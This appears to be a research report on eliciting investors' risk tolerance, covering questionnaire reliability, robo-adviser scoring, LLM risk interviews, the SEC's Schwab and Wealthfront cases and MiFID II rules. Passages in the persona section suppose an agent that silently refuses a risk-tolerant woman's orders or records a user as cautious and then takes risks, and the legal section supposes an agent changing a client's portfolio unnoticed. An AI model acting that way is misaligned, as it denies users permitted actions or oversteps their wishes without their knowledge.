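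Noise must explain part of the weak correlation between self-reports and behavioural tasks. People misread rows and choose carelessly, and two noisy scores correlate weakly even if they reflect the same attitude. *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior* (Schneider and Sutter, 2026) suggests that measurement error may be one reason studies have found mixed links between risk aversion and behaviour outside the laboratory. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With Frey and colleagues' averages for self-reports and tasks, this gives 0.06 / √(0.68 × 0.46), or about 0.11. Frey and colleagues corrected each pair of measures separately and still found a clear gap between self-reports and tasks.

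Noise could matter more in comparisons between behavioural tasks. Using averages from Bagaïni and colleagues, the corrected correlation is 0.20 / 0.25, or 0.8, which would mean that the tasks mostly measure the same thing badly. Using figures from Frey and colleagues, it is only 0.17. Their tasks ranged from lotteries to inflating a virtual balloon, which may explain the difference, and both results are rough because they use averages over many measures. With either set of figures, though, the corrected correlation between tasks and self-reports is below 0.3. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in agreement between pairs of measures. Agreement depended much more on whether both measures were of the same type and covered the same part of life.

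Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor from people's self-reports, much as psychologists extract general intelligence from a set of tests. Scores on this factor correlated at 0.85 across six months, which passes the benchmark for reliability. The factor covered self-reports and risky habits but hardly any of the behavioural tasks, and it accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in all 39 measures. A separate factor captured financial risk. A firm that wants a stable score should therefore ask several questions, including some about money.

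Dohmen and colleagues reached a similar view by looking at what the answers predict. People who gave themselves higher ratings on the general question also switched later in the lottery task, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex, income and many other differences. The general question predicted holding shares, self-employment, playing sport and smoking, while a question about one area of life was the best predictor within that area. In a 2005 version of the paper, they reported that their standard lottery measure did not predict all the behaviours they examined. However, people reported these behaviours in the same survey as their attitudes, so a tendency to see themselves as daring could have influenced both answers.

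*General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* (January 2026) challenges the general risk question. The study used a Swedish questionnaire to measure how much risks attract people separately from how often they take them. Many older scales mix the two by asking how likely someone is to do a risky thing, which makes it easier for "preference" to predict behaviour.

### What robo-advisers do with the answers

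Robo-advisers are online services that recommend or manage investments automatically, usually based on a short questionnaire. Michael Tertilt and Peter Scholz tested the questionnaires of seven German, three American and three British robo-advisers in spring 2016. According to Ross's summary in *To Advise, or Not to Advise* (2019), they sorted the questions into 35 subcategories covering general information, risk tolerance and risk capacity, and examined how different combinations of answers changed the risk profile and the recommended portfolio.

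The robo-advisers asked fewer questions on average than human advisers, and some of their questions had no effect on the risk assessment. A client who enters their income or debts will assume that the recommendation reflects them, and no one is warned if it doesn't.

Most of the questionnaires also fell short on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistent the answers to a set of questions are with one another. For *k* questions whose answers correlate at *c* on average, alpha is *kc* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*), and researchers often want at least 0.7. If *c* is 0.20, the average that Frey and colleagues found among self-reports, five questions give 0.56, and it takes ten to reach 0.7. Short questionnaires therefore tend to score badly, but the test is partly unfair to them, because the answers to a questionnaire that covers both tolerance and capacity should not all correlate.

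Scherer and Lehner, in *What drives robo advice*, entered 151,200 combinations of answers into the questionnaire of one of the largest American robo-advisers. The recommendations depended mainly on the type of investment goal and the time horizon. German firms seem to give attitudes more weight, and at most of the larger ones in 2021, the most influential answer was about risk aversion. But about three answers usually accounted for nearly everything the questionnaire could explain about these firms' recommendations. The firms also offered such different portfolios that two of them often had no similar one to recommend to the same client.

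Firms can use the same label for different levels of risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* reproduces three model portfolios from the American broker Charles Schwab, and the one labelled "aggressive" holds 80% in shares. *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a leading Chinese robo-adviser whose "Aggressive" strategy has a target of 47%. That is closer to Schwab's "conservative" portfolio, at 30%, than to its "aggressive" one. An agent that kept a user's "aggressive" label when moving their money from one firm to the other would considerably change their exposure to shares without breaking any rule.

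Yan and colleagues also showed that the layout of a questionnaire can change the result. They asked more than 3,000 experienced American investors how large a fall in a 100,000-dollar portfolio they could tolerate over a year. When "−40%" was at the bottom of the four options, 28% chose it, compared with 39% when it was at the top. Changing the order did not change the answers to factual questions such as age, which suggests that people rely on the layout when they have no settled answer.

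The same question shows how a fixed list of options can misrepresent a preference. The smallest loss on the list was 10%, so someone who could bear only 3% had to choose the same answer as someone who could bear 10%. The question specified a period of one year but not whether a temporary fall would count.

The researchers then ran a randomised trial with the Chinese firm, in which 7,141 clients answered the same 11 questions with either the safest or the riskiest options listed first. The firm adds up each client's scores and assigns a class from C1 to C5. The most risk-tolerant class, C5, included 48% of clients who saw the safest options first and 57% of those who saw the riskiest first. Among clients who bought the firm's managed strategies, those who had seen the riskiest options first put on average about 3,280 yuan more into the Aggressive strategy, compared with a typical purchase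 of 27,840 yuan, though the estimate is imprecise (standard error 1,660 yuan). Clients who saw the riskiest options first were also 2.5 percentage points less likely to buy any managed strategy, perhaps because the firm steered some of them towards one that felt too risky.

The firm enforces these classes in software. A client in C4 can buy products rated R1 to R4 but not R5. The order of the options on a screen therefore changes what a client may buy, and the enforcement point cannot detect the mistake because it receives only the class. A client who wants an R5 product can retake the questionnaire with a fair idea of which answers to give, so the limit mainly restricts people who accept their first result.

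Some changes in presentation matter less. *A comparison of risk preference elicitation methods and presentation formats* tested a game-like survey against a traditional questionnaire among members of a Dutch pension fund for construction workers. The presentation mattered less than the elicitation method and the differences between individuals.

### Copying the user or offering a menu

Because these measurements are so unreliable, a developer has to decide how closely an agent should follow them. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, whose work OpenAI funded, contrast two designs. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk as closely as possible. With off-the-shelf tools, the developer sets or tightly constrains each tool's attitude to risk, and the user chooses among several tools.

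The choice depends partly on why a person's attitude to risk matters. Suppose a financial adviser makes an investment that could have wiped out a cautious client's retirement savings, but it pays off. The client has lost nothing if their caution was only a strategy for ending up with enough money. But if they also care about not being exposed to such risks, the adviser has harmed them even though they are richer. The second view is a reason to use a proxy. A proxy is also better for any task in which the agent speaks for the user, such as writing their emails, because other people will take its decisions as the user's own.

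The case for a tool is that people can misjudge which risks serve them. Someone who picks the safest option for every investment will probably retire with much less money. Copying the user can also be ambiguous, because the same person may fear both short-term losses and a poor retirement, and an agent can't fully respect both fears. Developers also have their own reasons to set bounds, since they may share responsibility for a reckless agent.

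Several designs lie between the extremes. A developer can copy the user's attitude to risk within reasonable bounds, start from a default that adjusts slightly to each user, or make the agent more cautious as the sums at stake grow. For loss limits, copying within bounds is probably the most natural choice, because a program can enforce the bounds even if the agent copies the user's attitude inaccurately.

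A proxy needs a model of its user, which developers could build by training an AI system on the user's past choices or their answers to hypothetical ones. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that this data is good enough. They argue that hypothetical choices don't predict actual choices, that different elicitation methods give inconsistent results, and that some methods are much more reliable than others. They also advise against treating any formal theory of risk as a true description of a user. As a starting point, they propose sorting users into broad risk classes without a learned model.

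A model trained on one user's lottery choices would learn their mistakes along with their preferences, and its output would look more precise than the answers justify. Sorting users into a few risk classes requires less precise data. Developers can also test each class in advance and show users its record, as Schwab does with its three portfolios. LLM interviews might produce better data, but they would have to pass the same tests of reliability and validity.

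### What a risk class leaves out

Sorting people into classes leaves most of them unaffected by measurement error but gives those near a boundary a large error. If the classes were three equal groups, about 31% of people would change class within six months, even with a score as stable as Frey and colleagues' general factor, which has a correlation of 0.85. In Schwab's portfolios, moving from "conservative" to "moderate" raises the share of the money in equities from 30% to 60%. With a sliding scale, a small change in score would produce only a small change in the portfolio.

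Adding up the answers also loses information. The Chinese firm's total combines investment experience, risk tolerance and related topics, so a high score on experience can make up for a low one on tolerance. A total that includes capacity has the same flaw. A user who is very willing to take risks but needs the money for next year's rent could get a middling score, which understates their willingness and overstates their capacity.

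Sorting users into classes can also discard the most usable information they have given. A user who can't afford to lose more than 10% would probably be classed as "conservative". Schwab's conservative portfolio would have returned an average of 8.1% a year between 1970 and 2014, with volatility of 9.1%. Under a normal distribution, it has about a 2.3% chance of ending a year more than 10% down, which passes the year-end test from the previous section. But its largest loss over the period was 14.0%, and the other two portfolios had largest losses of 32.3% and 44.4%. If the user meant that a 10% loss must never happen, none of the three classes fits, and a program that has stored only the word "conservative" can't detect the mismatch because it no longer has the 10% limit.

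An agent could use the class to pick a portfolio and the user's own loss limit to cap how much money goes into it. Suppose a user with 10,000 chose the conservative portfolio and wanted to lose no more than 10% even if it repeated its worst loss of 14%. The cap would be 1,000 / 0.14, or about 7,100, with the rest in cash. This still relies on the future being no worse than the years from 1970 to 2014, but an error in the questionnaire could no longer remove the 10% limit.

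## Language models that interview the user about risk

A firm could replace its risk questionnaire with an interview conducted by an LLM. A tick box can't record all of an answer such as "I could live with a 20% fall, but I need 4,000 of this for rent next year." An LLM can use the whole answer, ask what the user means by a fall, and explain words the user doesn't know. The resulting limit will be better only if the model asks about the right things, interprets the replies correctly and keeps their qualifications when it records them.

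### Interviews with a known right answer

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) gave people preferences to act out, which provided known answers to check the interviews against. They recruited 64 people at a university and kept usable data from 60. Each participant read a story of 150 to 200 words about an investor, then answered the model's questions as that investor. Of the three investors, one liked fast-growing healthcare companies, one wanted steady income, and one took risks on undervalued companies. Each story implied three specific preferences, but neither the participant nor the model saw them as a list.

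The model asked questions until it judged that every topic was covered, which took a median of about five minutes. The researchers then had an LLM summarise the replies as a profile and told it to record "no information" for anything the participant had not mentioned. They counted how many of the three preferences each profile got right.

The model scored 70% on average. A human financial expert with the same instructions scored 85%, and guessing would score 50%. The model matched the expert on the growth investor (78% each) and came close on the income investor (82% against 89%), but it scored only 53% on the risk-taker, where the expert scored 89%. The expert interviewed only three people per investor, so 89% means eight preferences out of nine, and the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

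Some errors arose because participants confused growth shares with value shares, or cyclical shares with non-cyclical ones. One investor was interested in consumer discretionary companies, which sell things people can put off buying, but asked for shares that don't follow the economic cycle. Those companies do follow it, so no portfolio could satisfy both wishes. The model did not reliably resolve such conflicts, and sometimes it recorded a preference that contradicted what the person had said, which Takayanagi and colleagues call preference hallucination. This was more likely when people were unsure or contradicted themselves, which is when an interview should help most.

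Participants then discussed four companies with the model and ranked them by how much they wanted to invest in each. Among the 29 people in the part of the study that tested personalised advice, the correlation between their ranking and an expert's was 0.11 when the model had no profile and 0.31 when it had one. If the profile had captured more than half of the preferences, the correlation was 0.48. Otherwise it was −0.23, so people tended to prefer the companies that suited their investor least. The negative figure is uncertain because the group was so small, but the difference between good and bad profiles was statistically significant.

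The participants hardly noticed the difference between the two versions. On a seven-point scale of whether the adviser understood their needs, they gave the version with a profile an average of 5.72 and the version without one 5.76. The other 31 people compared a cheerful, extroverted adviser with a conscientious one. Their rankings matched the expert's less closely after they talked to the extrovert (0.12 against 0.26), yet they were more willing to use it again. A firm that relied on customer satisfaction to check its interviews would therefore learn little about whether the recorded preferences were right.

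The study is only partial evidence about loss limits, because the preferences mostly concerned kinds of company rather than how much the investor could bear to lose, and nobody filled in a form for comparison. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, was small even in late 2024, when the researchers ran the study, so its 70% is a poor guide to current models. The finding that people can't recognise bad advice probably applies better to current models, because it depends on the people as well as the model.

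### Guessing from who the user is

A model can also infer a user's risk tolerance from their age, job or hobbies instead of asking questions. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested this with personas, short descriptions of imaginary people. They proposed a metric, the Risk Disparity Score, and assessed whether a model's answers show the degree of caution that fits the persona.

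In the paper's first version, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) tested two small open models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, on increasingly hard tasks. An LLM wrote 400 personas, half men and half women. The models first classified each persona as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, then played the persona and divided $10 between a US stock fund and a government bond.

Finally, the models chose between gambles and certain sums, still in character. The researchers fitted prospect theory to these choices. In this theory, a gain of *x* is worth *x*^*α* to a person and a loss of *x* is worth −*λx*^*β*. If *α* and *β* are equal, a *λ* above 1 means losses weigh more than equal gains, as they do for most people.

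| | Llama, men | Llama, women | OLMo, men | OLMo, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as risk-averse | 24.5% | 94.5% | 16% | 90% |
| Dollars out of 10 put in shares | 6.33 | 5.11 | 7.13 | 6.50 |
| Weight on losses (*λ*) | 0.52 | 0.49 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

The large difference in the labels shrinks in the simple investment and disappears in the gambles. Llama labelled nearly all the women risk-averse, then chose for them as if a loss mattered about half as much as a gain. An agent could write "cautious" in a user's profile and then take risks that a cautious person would refuse.

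Researchers disagree about whether the result in the first row is a success. Liu and colleagues count it as one because earlier studies found women more cautious on average. Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI for Finance*, treat gender and country as attributes that should not affect a person's risk score, and found that changing them shifted the scores from GPT, Claude, Gemini and several open models. The second view is better for setting one person's limit, because an average difference between groups is weak evidence about an individual. If an agent started a risk-tolerant woman at "risk-averse" without telling her, she could not tell why it kept refusing her orders.

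Liu and colleagues then tried to improve the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make one of two replies more likely than the other. For each persona, they paired a statement that matched its risk label with one that didn't. The labels came from the classification task, so training could make a model's choices match its labels but could not correct a wrong label.

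On new personas, the training mainly changed how the models treated losses. Before training, Llama's *λ* was 0.32 for personas described as cautious about both gains and losses and 0.42 for those described as bold about both, though the cautious personas should have had the higher value. After training, the values were 0.55 and 0.16, which is the right order, but even the cautious personas' *λ* was still well below 1. The published version also tested in-context learning, where the prompt includes worked examples, and reports the improvement on losses for DPO.

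### Following a stated level too closely

More recent work finds that a model's gambles do depend on the persona, contrary to the earlier result, at least when the prompt describes the person's attitude to risk. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) gave agents personas on a five-step scale from cautious to bold and fitted a risk parameter to their choices. The rank correlation between the step and the parameter was between 0.88 and 0.93, depending on how the researchers wrote the personas. Describing the person's disposition produced a much wider range of behaviour than describing their personality traits. The high rank correlation shows that bolder personas took more risk, but not that an agent on the second step takes the amount of risk that a user on the second step wants.

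Current models may rely too heavily on what the user says. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a survey that asked American households the same four-option risk question in 2007 and 2009. Among households where the same person answered both times, 41% chose a different option in 2009. The researchers gave seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the details of 800 of these households and asked what share of its financial assets each household should hold in stocks. They then changed only the risk answer.

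For households whose answer had changed, the recommended allocation to shares moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by at most 4.2 points on average, so randomness in the models explains little of the change.

The previous section described how unreliable such answers are, and there is a standard way to work out how much weight they deserve. Let *ρ* be the correlation between a person's two answers, and *R*² the share of the variation in answers that facts such as age and income predict. When the answer moves by one level, the best estimate of the person's attitude moves by

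(*ρ* − *R*²) / (1 − *R*²)

levels. In this survey *ρ* was 0.47 and *R*² was 0.21, which gives 0.33. To estimate how the models would treat a perfect answer, Bakshi and colleagues told them that the answers were very reliable. By that yardstick, the models' ordinary advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as it should.

The 2008 financial crisis happened between the two interviews, so some people must have really changed their minds. Even if the answers had a reliability of 0.8, which is higher than that of any single question the researchers know of, six models would still overreact by 30% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's reaction would be about right.

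*One Size Fits None* (2026) also found that stated tolerance dominates the models' allocations, and criticised them for neglecting capacity, including the client's age, income and need for cash. The models that Bakshi and colleagues tested do use age. When the client's answer was the boldest on a scale from 0 to 10, the models recommended an average of 85% in stocks for clients under 40 and 55% for those 60 and over. Adjusting for age makes some allowance for capacity, but it wouldn't help a 35-year-old who needs the money for next year's rent.

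### How the conversation changes the answer

A language model that interviews a user about risk can fill in preferences the user never mentioned with its own tendencies. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) compared 29 models with 547 people and found the models slightly more cautious and less varied. Models' tendencies also differ by developer. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026), GPT came out as moderately aggressive, Gemini as moderate and Llama as more conservative. Two users who forget to mention how they feel about losses could therefore get different limits because their banks use different models.

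Some of this caution comes from safety training. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest makes them more risk-averse, even when prompts push against it. But falling back on a default portfolio can also make advice riskier. When Bakshi and colleagues added a note that clients' answers about risk are unreliable, most models moved clients towards a standard middle portfolio. The average stock allocation for clients who had refused to take any financial risk rose from 4% to 22%, which is far too risky for anyone who meant that refusal.

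The model may also follow the user's latest mood. Bakshi and colleagues showed the models a client's previous answer beside a new answer one level away. The models followed the new answer, and their advice moved by 33.5 points on average. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (2026) combined pictures with investment decisions and found that models could identify the rational choice and still make an irrational one. Neither experiment followed a real person through a bad week in the market, when a frightened user might tell an agent to sell everything and later regret it.

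Leading questions could also change the user's answers, though this worry is more speculative. "Could you sit through a temporary dip of 20%?" and "How would you feel if you lost 2,000?" can describe the same event to someone with 10,000, but will probably get different answers. In the closest measurement, Yan and colleagues changed people's stated loss tolerance by reversing the order of the options on a form. Takayanagi and colleagues varied the adviser's personality but not how leading its questions were, and Bakshi and colleagues used one fixed question.

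Even asking that fixed question had a small effect. When the client replied that nothing had changed, Claude Sonnet 5.5 recommended 2.8 points less in stocks than when it didn't ask.

Finally, the summary may drop a qualification. Suppose the user with 10,000, who needs 4,000 of it for rent, is recorded in the profile only as "accepts a 20% fall". They meant to risk losing 1,200, a fifth of the remaining 6,000, but the profile permits a loss of 2,000. The profile is accurate but incomplete, so a reviewer who sees nothing else has no reason to question it. Researchers have shown that summaries can drop an agent's instructions, as in the email test described earlier. There is no separate figure for how often this happens in risk interviews, because the 70% accuracy that Takayanagi and colleagues report combines interview and summary errors.

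### Follow-up questions and examples

One argument for interviews is that a model, unlike a form, can ask a follow-up question when something looks wrong. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with 200 households and scripted replies. In one version, the client said that the changed answer was a mistake, and in another, that the change was deliberate. A good adviser should ignore the mistake and respond fully to the deliberate change.

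| What the models received | Unwanted movement after a mistake | Response to a deliberate change, compared with advising at once |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers, with no explanation | 33.5 points | 100% |
| Both answers and a note that such answers are unreliable | 17.8 points | 52% |
| Both answers, a clarifying question and the client's reply | 1.9 points | 112% |

The question worked far better than the warning for every model. But putting the same question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well as a conversation. The improvement came from the extra information. An online form could also collect this information by asking, "Last time you chose a different answer. Did you mean to change it?"

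A form can't easily work out which question to ask or interpret an unexpected reply. This test covered neither, since the researchers supplied the question and wrote clear answers. The model in the study by Takayanagi and colleagues had to do both, in interviews of about 15 turns, and it still scored close to chance on the risk-taker. A current model would probably do better, but the participants would still be confused about financial terms.

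Examples could help with that confusion. A model could ask the user who can't afford to lose more than 10% of 10,000 whether it would matter if the balance fell to 8,900 in March but was back at 10,200 by December. If not, the limit applies at the end of the year, and the agent could hold up to 6,800 in the fund from the earlier example. If so, the limit applies at every moment and the cap is 5,100. A form that covered every such ambiguity would be very long, whereas a model could ask only the questions whose answers would change the cap.

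The example is also leading, because the investor recovers the loss. A user who hears only about temporary losses may agree to more risk than they would otherwise accept. A designer could reduce this danger by having an ordinary program generate the examples from the fund's figures, including some in which the loss is permanent.

The program needs a limit to enforce even before the user has answered. It can leave a field blank if the user hasn't mentioned it. If two of the user's statements conflict, it can apply the stricter one and ask the user about the conflict, since users are more likely to notice when it wrongly refuses an action than when it wrongly allows one.

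## Schwab, Wealthfront and the suitability rules for automated advice

Once a firm has recorded a client's risk profile, by form or interview, software turns it into a portfolio. Clients can see their answers and the resulting portfolio, but rarely the rules that connect them. Two of the SEC's enforcement cases against robo-advisers concerned such rules. In 2018 the SEC found that Wealthfront had promised a check that its software did not perform, and in 2022 it found that Charles Schwab had set the amount of cash in its portfolios to earn money for the company. Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

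### How a score selects a portfolio

Schwab has published its scoring method for the version of its robo-adviser that independent advisers offer to their clients. According to Schwab, the questionnaire has up to 14 questions, of which five measure risk capacity and five measure willingness to take risks. Answers that imply more risk earn more points, and the points produce two scores of up to 100 each, which count equally towards the recommended portfolio.

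Equal weighting lets willingness make up for a lack of capacity, the flaw noted earlier. A client who scores 20 for capacity and 100 for willingness has the same average as a client who scores 60 for both. A program that used the lower score would rate them 20 and 60. Schwab explains capacity in terms of a person's income and wealth, but its capacity score leaves out total income and liquid wealth because the questionnaire covers only one goal. The score depends instead on factors like what the money is for and when the client will need it.

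This kind of scoring can easily hide a user's loss limit. One question in Schwab's *Investor Profile Questionnaire*, a general paper form, offers five hypothetical plans with likely worst-case losses from 5.1% to 25.8% a year. A user who can't afford to lose more than 10% has to choose the safest plan, because the next one could lose 10.6%, and that choice earns no points. If the same user says they would buy more of a share that had fallen 25%, they gain eight points, and the total no longer shows that they ruled out four of the five plans.

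The robo-adviser has 81 portfolios, which Schwab groups into six risk profiles. The table gives the share of each in stocks as of April 2025 and, for comparison, the labels of the three Schwab model portfolios described earlier.

| Robo-adviser's risk profile | Share in stocks | Model portfolio in the same range |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 20% | None |
| Moderately Conservative | 29–37% | "Conservative" (30%) |
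| Moderate | 42–50% | None |
| Moderate Growth | 58–66% | "Moderate" (60%) |
| Growth | 72–81% | "Aggressive" (80%) |
| Aggressive Growth | 88–94% | None |

Even within one company, "conservative" can mean a portfolio with 20% or 30% in stocks, so an agent that stores a client's risk profile should store the percentage as well as the word.

The mapping also differs between firms. A personal finance blogger at The Finance Buff answered the 12 questions that Schwab's robo-adviser asked when it was new, and received a portfolio with 77% in stocks and 7.3% in cash. Wealthfront and Betterment, another robo-adviser, both gave the blogger 90% in stocks. All three portfolios were riskier than the blogger's actual investments.

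### Why Schwab's portfolios held so much cash

Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, the robo-adviser that Schwab launched in 2015, kept between 6% and just under 30% of every portfolio in cash, with more for cautious clients. Schwab moved this cash to its own bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab's official disclosures from March 2015 to November 2018 said the amount of cash in clients' portfolios was set by a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" that would seek optimal returns. Its advertisements promised no advisory fees and no hidden fees. Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's director of enforcement, said that in reality the amount of cash "was decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

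Schwab's own analyses had shown that the cash would usually reduce clients' returns without reducing their risk. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose stocks return 7% a year on average with a volatility of 16%, bonds return 4% with a volatility of 5%, cash returns a steady 1%, and stocks and bonds move independently. A portfolio with 60% in stocks, 20% in bonds and 20% in cash has an expected return of 5.2% and a volatility of 9.7%. A portfolio with 59% in stocks, 41% in bonds and no cash has the same volatility but an expected return of 5.8%. For a client with $10,000, the difference is almost $60 a year.

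The SEC's press release says that the cash would hurt returns "under most market conditions". The order is more carefully worded and refers to conditions in which other assets do better than cash. Other assets sometimes do worse, as in 2022, when stocks and bonds both fell and cash would have softened the loss.

Checking a loss limit would not have exposed the problem. In the invented example, the chance of ending a year more than 10% down is 5.8% with the cash and 5.1% without it, and both portfolios would have met a cap on stocks. A firm still has to choose among the portfolios that pass, and Schwab's interest in the cash affected that choice. Cash can also limit a client's losses, as in the earlier examples, so a client who sees 30% in cash can't tell whether it is there to protect them or to benefit the firm.

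Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to settle the case. About $52 million was profit the SEC wanted returned, with interest, and $135 million was a penalty. They also had to hire an independent consultant to review their policies on disclosure and advertising.

Schwab defended the arrangement in a statement quoted in Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million* (2022). The firm said that clients could choose to pay no advisory fee in return for letting it hold some of their money in cash, and that it did not hide how it made money. Some clients would probably accept that exchange, but they would need to know how much the cash was likely to cost them to compare it with an ordinary fee.

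The size of the cash holdings was harder to challenge than the way Schwab described them. Clients argued in a class action that Schwab had breached its duty to them by putting so much of their money in cash. A federal judge in California dismissed the case on 7 June 2022, six days before the SEC announced its settlement (ThinkAdvisor, 2022).

### Wealthfront's missing check

Wealthfront's case concerns a rule that software could have enforced. The firm offered tax-loss harvesting, which means selling investments that have fallen in value and using the loss to offset the client's taxable gains or income. American tax law disallows the deduction for a wash sale, in which the client buys the same or a "substantially identical" security within 30 days of the sale.

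Suppose a client's holding in a fund has fallen from 5,000 to 4,600, and the software sells it to record a loss of 400. Ten days later, the client pays in more money, and the software buys the fund again to restore the planned mix. If the repurchase is as large as the sale, the client can no longer use the 400 loss that year, but can usually claim it in a later year.

From October 2012 to mid-May 2016, Wealthfront told clients in a document on its website that it monitored all their accounts "to avoid any transactions that might trigger a wash sale". The SEC found that the software "was not programmed" to do this. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), wash sales could happen when the software rebalanced a portfolio or when a client asked for a trade. At least 31% of the accounts in the tax-loss programme had wash sales during that period.

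The amounts were much smaller than that percentage suggests. Wash sales made up about 2.3% of the losses that Wealthfront harvested for clients from 2014 to 2016. Many of the affected clients probably lost little, so the missing check would have been hard to notice from an account statement.

A program could prevent most wash sales by checking each order against the past 30 days of trades. It would block the purchase of any security the client had sold at a loss in that period, and block the sale at a loss of any security the client had bought in that period. The check would have to cover every order, including those from rebalancing, deposits and the client's own instructions. The program would also need a list of which funds count as substantially identical, and it would have no record of purchases the client made at another firm.

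Wealthfront had no written procedure for checking that its description of the monitoring matched what the software did. An engineer who compared the two could have found the discrepancy without looking at any client's account. The SEC fined the firm $250,000, though the penalty also covered unrelated violations, including undisclosed payments to bloggers who referred clients. The main anti-fraud rule the SEC applied to the false statement requires only negligence, so a firm can break it without meaning to deceive anyone.

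### What American law requires

An American firm that manages clients' portfolios is usually an investment adviser under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. It has a fiduciary duty to act in its clients' best interest, give advice that suits them, and disclose its conflicts of interest fully enough for clients to give informed consent. SEC staff confirmed in February 2017 guidance that robo-advisers are fiduciaries too, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis.

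The SEC's guidance covers disclosure, suitability and compliance programmes. The SEC (2017) described its contents as "suggestions" for meeting existing duties. According to COMPLY, a firm that advises on financial regulation, SEC staff asked robo-advisers to consider whether their questions collect enough information, whether clients can understand the questions, and whether the robo-adviser deals with inconsistent answers. For example, a website could show a pop-up box when a client who wants no losses also asks for the highest possible return. Such checks catch contradictions, but not a wrong answer that is consistent with the others.

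Many robo-advisers also let clients choose a portfolio other than the one recommended, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2017) notes. The guidance suggests that firms explain why the recommended portfolio may fit better, but doesn't require them to refuse the change. The profile is therefore a recommendation that the client can override. That is reasonable for a person deciding about their own money, but an AI agent with access to the account could make the same change unless the firm can tell the agent from the client.

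Critics thought the SEC was too lenient. *Fiduciary double standard gives robos a free ride*, a 2017 opinion article in InvestmentNews, argued that regulators were not holding robo-advisers to the same standard as human advisers. It quoted SEC staff's observation that automated advice may depend "primarily, if not solely" on an online questionnaire. Human advisers can ask about anything that seems odd, but the evidence on questionnaires and interviews in earlier sections gives little reason to assume that they always record the right preference.

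Brokers have separate duties under Regulation Best Interest, which has applied since June 2020. When a broker recommends an investment or strategy to a retail customer, it must have a reasonable basis for believing the recommendation is in the customer's best interest. It must also disclose important facts, address conflicts of interest and maintain procedures for following the rule. The duty applies at the time of the recommendation, so a broker generally doesn't have to monitor the account afterward unless it has agreed to. An account in which the customer's own agent places orders without a recommendation from the broker mostly falls outside the rule.

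### What European law requires

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires a suitability assessment for both investment advice and portfolio management, according to the EU's securities regulator (ESMA, 2018). Under the detailed rules, an investment must meet the client's objectives, including their risk tolerance, and the client must be able to bear the risks financially and have the knowledge and experience to understand them. These tests are separate, and a high score on one can't make up for failing another. This is closer to taking the lower of two scores than to averaging them, as Schwab does.

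ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023) explain how firms should apply these rules. They define robo-advice as advice or portfolio management through an automated or semi-automated system that clients use directly. This definition would cover an LLM that a firm uses to advise clients. Robo-advisers should tell clients how far humans are involved, which information the advice depends on, and how and when the firm will update that information.

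Several of ESMA's recommendations address the measurement problems described earlier. Firms should not ask about several things in one question or use a layout that steers people towards an answer. ESMA mentions fonts, line spacing and the order of the questions, but not the order of the answers, which changed clients' risk classes in the Chinese trial. Firms should also consider showing clients examples of possible losses and assessing how the clients respond.

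Many people overestimate how much they know about investing, so firms should avoid relying on clients' self-assessments. A firm can ask which products a client has bought and how often, instead of asking whether they are experienced. It should also check that the answers are consistent with one another. An LLM with access to the client's past trades could do this well, because it could ask about any conflict between those trades and the experience the client describes.

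Firms must also match client profiles to products carefully. ESMA warns that tools that classify clients or products too broadly are not fit for purpose, which is a problem for systems with only three or five risk classes.

ESMA makes the firm responsible for the result. Firms should not suggest that the client decides whether an investment is suitable, and a disclaimer does not remove their responsibility. An advice service could not avoid this responsibility by having its LLM ask the client, "Do you confirm that this portfolio is suitable for you?"

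### When the profile is out of date

A profile that was accurate when the client filled in the form can be wrong a year later. ESMA lists events that may change what suits a client, such as a new child, a less secure job or an approaching retirement. Software can increase the harm by following an old profile precisely.

Suppose a user has $10,000 and a profile that calls for 60% in stocks. Stocks then fall by 30% while the rest of the portfolio keeps its value, leaving $8,200, of which $4,200 is in stocks. To get back to 60%, the software buys another $720 of stocks. That is sensible if the user's circumstances haven't changed. But if they lost their job in the same downturn, the software has increased their exposure to stocks when they are less able to afford a further loss.

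Clients often have to start the update themselves. Schwab tells clients in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that if they want a different allocation, they should retake the questionnaire and adjust their answers to their new risk tolerance. It also advises people with long-term or unchanged goals to stay the course. A client who has lost a job may not think to log in and update the questionnaire.

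Asking everyone more often would create different errors, because many clients would change class even if their attitudes had not changed. It is probably better to update facts often and attitudes rarely. Software can shorten a ten-year time horizon by one year every year without asking the client, and can prompt the client to update their income when regular deposits stop. It can leave the client's answers about risk tolerance alone unless the client wants to change them.

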